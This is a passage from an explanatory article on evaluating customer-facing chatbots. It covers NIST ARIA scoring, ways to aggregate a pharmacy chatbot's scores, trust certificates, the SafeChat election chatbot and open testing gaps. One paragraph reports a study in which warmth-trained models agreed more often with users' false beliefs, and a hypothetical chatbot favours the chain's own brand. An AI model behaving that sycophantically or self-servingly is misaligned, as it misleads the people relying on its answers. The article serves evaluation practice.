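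Choices further down the tree also affect the overall score. NIST took the median of the items in field testers' questionnaires, which was 5.00 for B, while the mean would have been 3.33. With the mean, B's field-testing score falls to 3.46, red teaming becomes its worst level, and its overall score drops from 4.29 to 3.55.

The tree also averages experts' labels with users' opinions. In field testing of C, annotators' labels gave a risk of 3.56 and users' answers gave 2.03, which average to 2.80. For B, users' answers gave the higher risk, at 5.00 against 3.58. The two groups answered different questions, so these gaps don't directly measure misplaced trust. But an evaluator who wants to know whether users see a chatbot's faults needs both figures, because averaging them removes the difference. NIST also asked field testers whether they trusted the application and could rely on it, but left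 those answers out of the score for the application's validity and reliability.

NIST plans to add margins of error and to try weighting the items. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for people who want to run their own. A pharmacy chain could use the manual to organise its tests, but ARIA is not a certification programme.

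### Averages, pass marks and profiles

Suppose the pharmacy chain has turned its results into a score out of 100 for each dimension. The chatbot gets 94 for competence, 88 for reliability, 90 for human interaction and 52 for value alignment, because it often recommends the chain's own brand when a cheaper product is just as good. The verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 81 |
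| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) | 79 |
| Worst score | 52 |
| Pass mark of 70 on every dimension | Fail |
| Unmerged profile | 94, 88, 90, 52 |

An average lets high scores on some dimensions offset low scores on others. A rival chatbot that scored between 80 and 82 on every dimension would also average 81, though it would treat customers much more fairly. The geometric mean penalizes uneven scores, but here it lowers the result by only two points. Changing the weights has a larger effect. The first chatbot scores 87 if value alignment counts for 10% and the other dimensions for 30% each, but 75 if value alignment counts for 40% and the others for 20% each. A company that chooses its own weights will be tempted to choose ones that raise its score.

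The four scores also use different units. A point of competence might mean one more correct answer in 100, while a point of value alignment might mean one more honest recommendation. Adding the scores means assuming that these two gains are worth the same to a customer.

Pass marks avoid this problem, because a chatbot can't make up for bad recommendations with clear prose. But a small difference in score can decide whether a chatbot passes or fails. Suppose the pass mark is 70 on a random sample of 100 questions. A chatbot that would succeed on 75% of all possible questions has about a 10% chance of failing. If it's equally good on all four dimensions and each has its own test of 100 questions, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one by bad luck. A chatbot whose true rate is only 65% has about a 17% chance of passing any single test. Larger samples reduce both errors.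 Evaluators can also require the bottom of the margin of error to be above the pass mark.

A pass mark for a whole dimension can hide a dangerous fault, because the dimension's score is an average. A chatbot that scores 94% on competence could give all its wrong answers to people on blood thinners. It is better to set pass marks for specific failures, such as approving ibuprofen for someone on warfarin or showing one customer another's prescriptions. The chain may want to allow none of the most serious failures in testing. Even if 300 tests produce no leak, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

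An unmerged profile loses the least information and lets readers apply their own priorities, but it's the hardest to use. A manager can compare four numbers for two chatbots, but few customers will compare 20 numbers for five, and some will look only at the biggest. The chain could combine the methods without using an average. It would refuse to launch a chatbot that fails on a specific serious harm, then publish the remaining results as a profile.

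### When improving one dimension harms another

A change that improves one dimension can make another worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable...* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to reply more warmly, then compared each with its original version. The warm versions made substantially more errors and more often agreed with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. When the researchers trained some of the models to be colder instead, accuracy did not fall in the same way, so the warmth probably caused the problems, not the extra training.

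Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a developer who reran only those after making the chatbot friendlier would have missed the loss of accuracy. The models are now old, and the experiment doesn't prove that a warm chatbot has to be inaccurate. Training for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the loss.

Averaging the scores can make a chatbot appear to have improved when one dimension has become worse. If warmer replies raise a pharmacy chatbot's score for human interaction from 80 to 92 but lower its competence from 90 to 80, the average of the four dimensions rises by half a point, even though the chatbot gives twice as many wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore repeat all the tests after changing any one dimension, include some questions from users who are upset or mistaken, and report each score before and after the change.

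### Certificates for users

In their 2023 review of chatbot testing, Srivastava and colleagues propose giving users the results as trust certificates. An evaluator would test a chatbot under controlled conditions for a property such as bias, then issue a certificate that tells users what behaviour to expect. They assume that informed users can make the best decisions for themselves.

They also cite work by Bakirtzis and colleagues on certifying autonomous systems, in which a certificate lists conditions of use and a set of properties for each, rather than one property that holds everywhere. Evaluators can add conditions later. This suits chatbots well. The pharmacy's certificate might record that the version tested in October 2026 warned 97% of test customers who mentioned warfarin in English, and that nobody has tested it on questions about children's doses. The certificate should lapse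 when the chain or its supplier changes the model.

A short certificate can also mislead people if they take a badge about bias as a sign that the chatbot is right about medicines. As with warning labels, the chain should run a trial before it puts a certificate on its website, to see whether customers who see the certificate reject more wrong advice and still follow the right advice.

### SafeChat's labels

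*SafeChat* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2025) builds some of these ideas into a working framework for making chatbots that answer only from approved sources. The designer supplies pairs of questions and answers, and the chatbot matches each user's message to the nearest question and links the answer to its source. It can shorten a long answer, but only by selecting text from the original. It deflects questions the designer has marked off limits, such as "Whom should I vote for?"

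The researchers used SafeChat to make an election chatbot for South Carolina with 41 pairs of questions and answers, 30 from the state's election commission and 11 from a nonprofit voting guide. Users could switch between SafeChat, Google Search and a language model, Mixtral 8x7b. SafeChat's answers carried a confidence score, shown in green for 0.9 or more, orange for 0.7 to 0.9 and red below that. Search results were always labeled "Unsure" in orange, and the language model's replies "Unknown" in red.

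Those last two labels describe the tool rather than the individual answer. A correct reply from the language model got the same red label as an invented one, so the label couldn't help users tell them apart. SafeChat's own score varies between answers, but the researchers don't report how often its green answers were right.

A survey about the chatbot, run at a South Carolina university shortly before the 2024 election, received 47 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the accuracy of its answers to four prepared questions at 3.92 to 4.34 on average. When they asked a question of their own, the average was 3.19. These ratings are opinions from people who may not have known the right answers, and the survey doesn't show whether the labels changed what anyone believed.

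The rating for people's own questions was probably lower because the chatbot answered only from approved text. In earlier focus groups, older people named five kinds of election information that voters want, including where to vote and who the candidates are. The official answers from South Carolina and Mississippi covered only one of the five, election procedures. A chatbot limited to those answers will rarely invent a polling place, but it also can't tell voters where to vote. A report needs to give both its error rate and the share of questions it answered, because the first alone would make it look better than it is and the second alone would make it look worse.

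### Five gaps in testing

The 2023 review listed five open problems in chatbot testing, and progress since then has been uneven. One problem was a lack of rigour, as companies tested whatever suited their narrow goals and no common framework could guarantee any degree of trust. This gap has narrowed. Besides ARIA's manual, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that NIST opened for comment in August, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. A network of government institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on best practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But a method that each organisation adapts to its own needs doesn't guarantee a minimum standard, so two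 companies could both follow NIST's draft and set very different pass marks.

Reproducibility has improved more in research than in business. Repeated runs and cheap checks for model changes help evaluators, but a pharmacy whose chatbot runs on a model rented from another company still can't always reproduce the problem a customer complained about.

The long-term effects of chatbots are still the least understood. The review's example was a company that saves money on staff and later loses customers who disliked the service. Most experiments since then lasted a single session, and the four-week study of Snapchat's chatbot had 27 participants. Randomised trials have grown to more than a thousand people, which improves their measurement of immediate effects but not of lasting ones.

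Companies also told users too little about chatbots' weaknesses. Researchers now know much more about which warnings, links and confidence displays help, but practice has changed less, and ChatGPT still shows its general warning.

The last problem was inclusion. Few studies recruit the people most likely to struggle, although evaluators can now test for differences linked to users' names on a large scale, and some surveys report results by age, sex and country. The pharmacy chain could do better than most researchers by testing its chatbot in its own shops, where older customers, people with poor eyesight and people who speak little English already collect their prescriptions.
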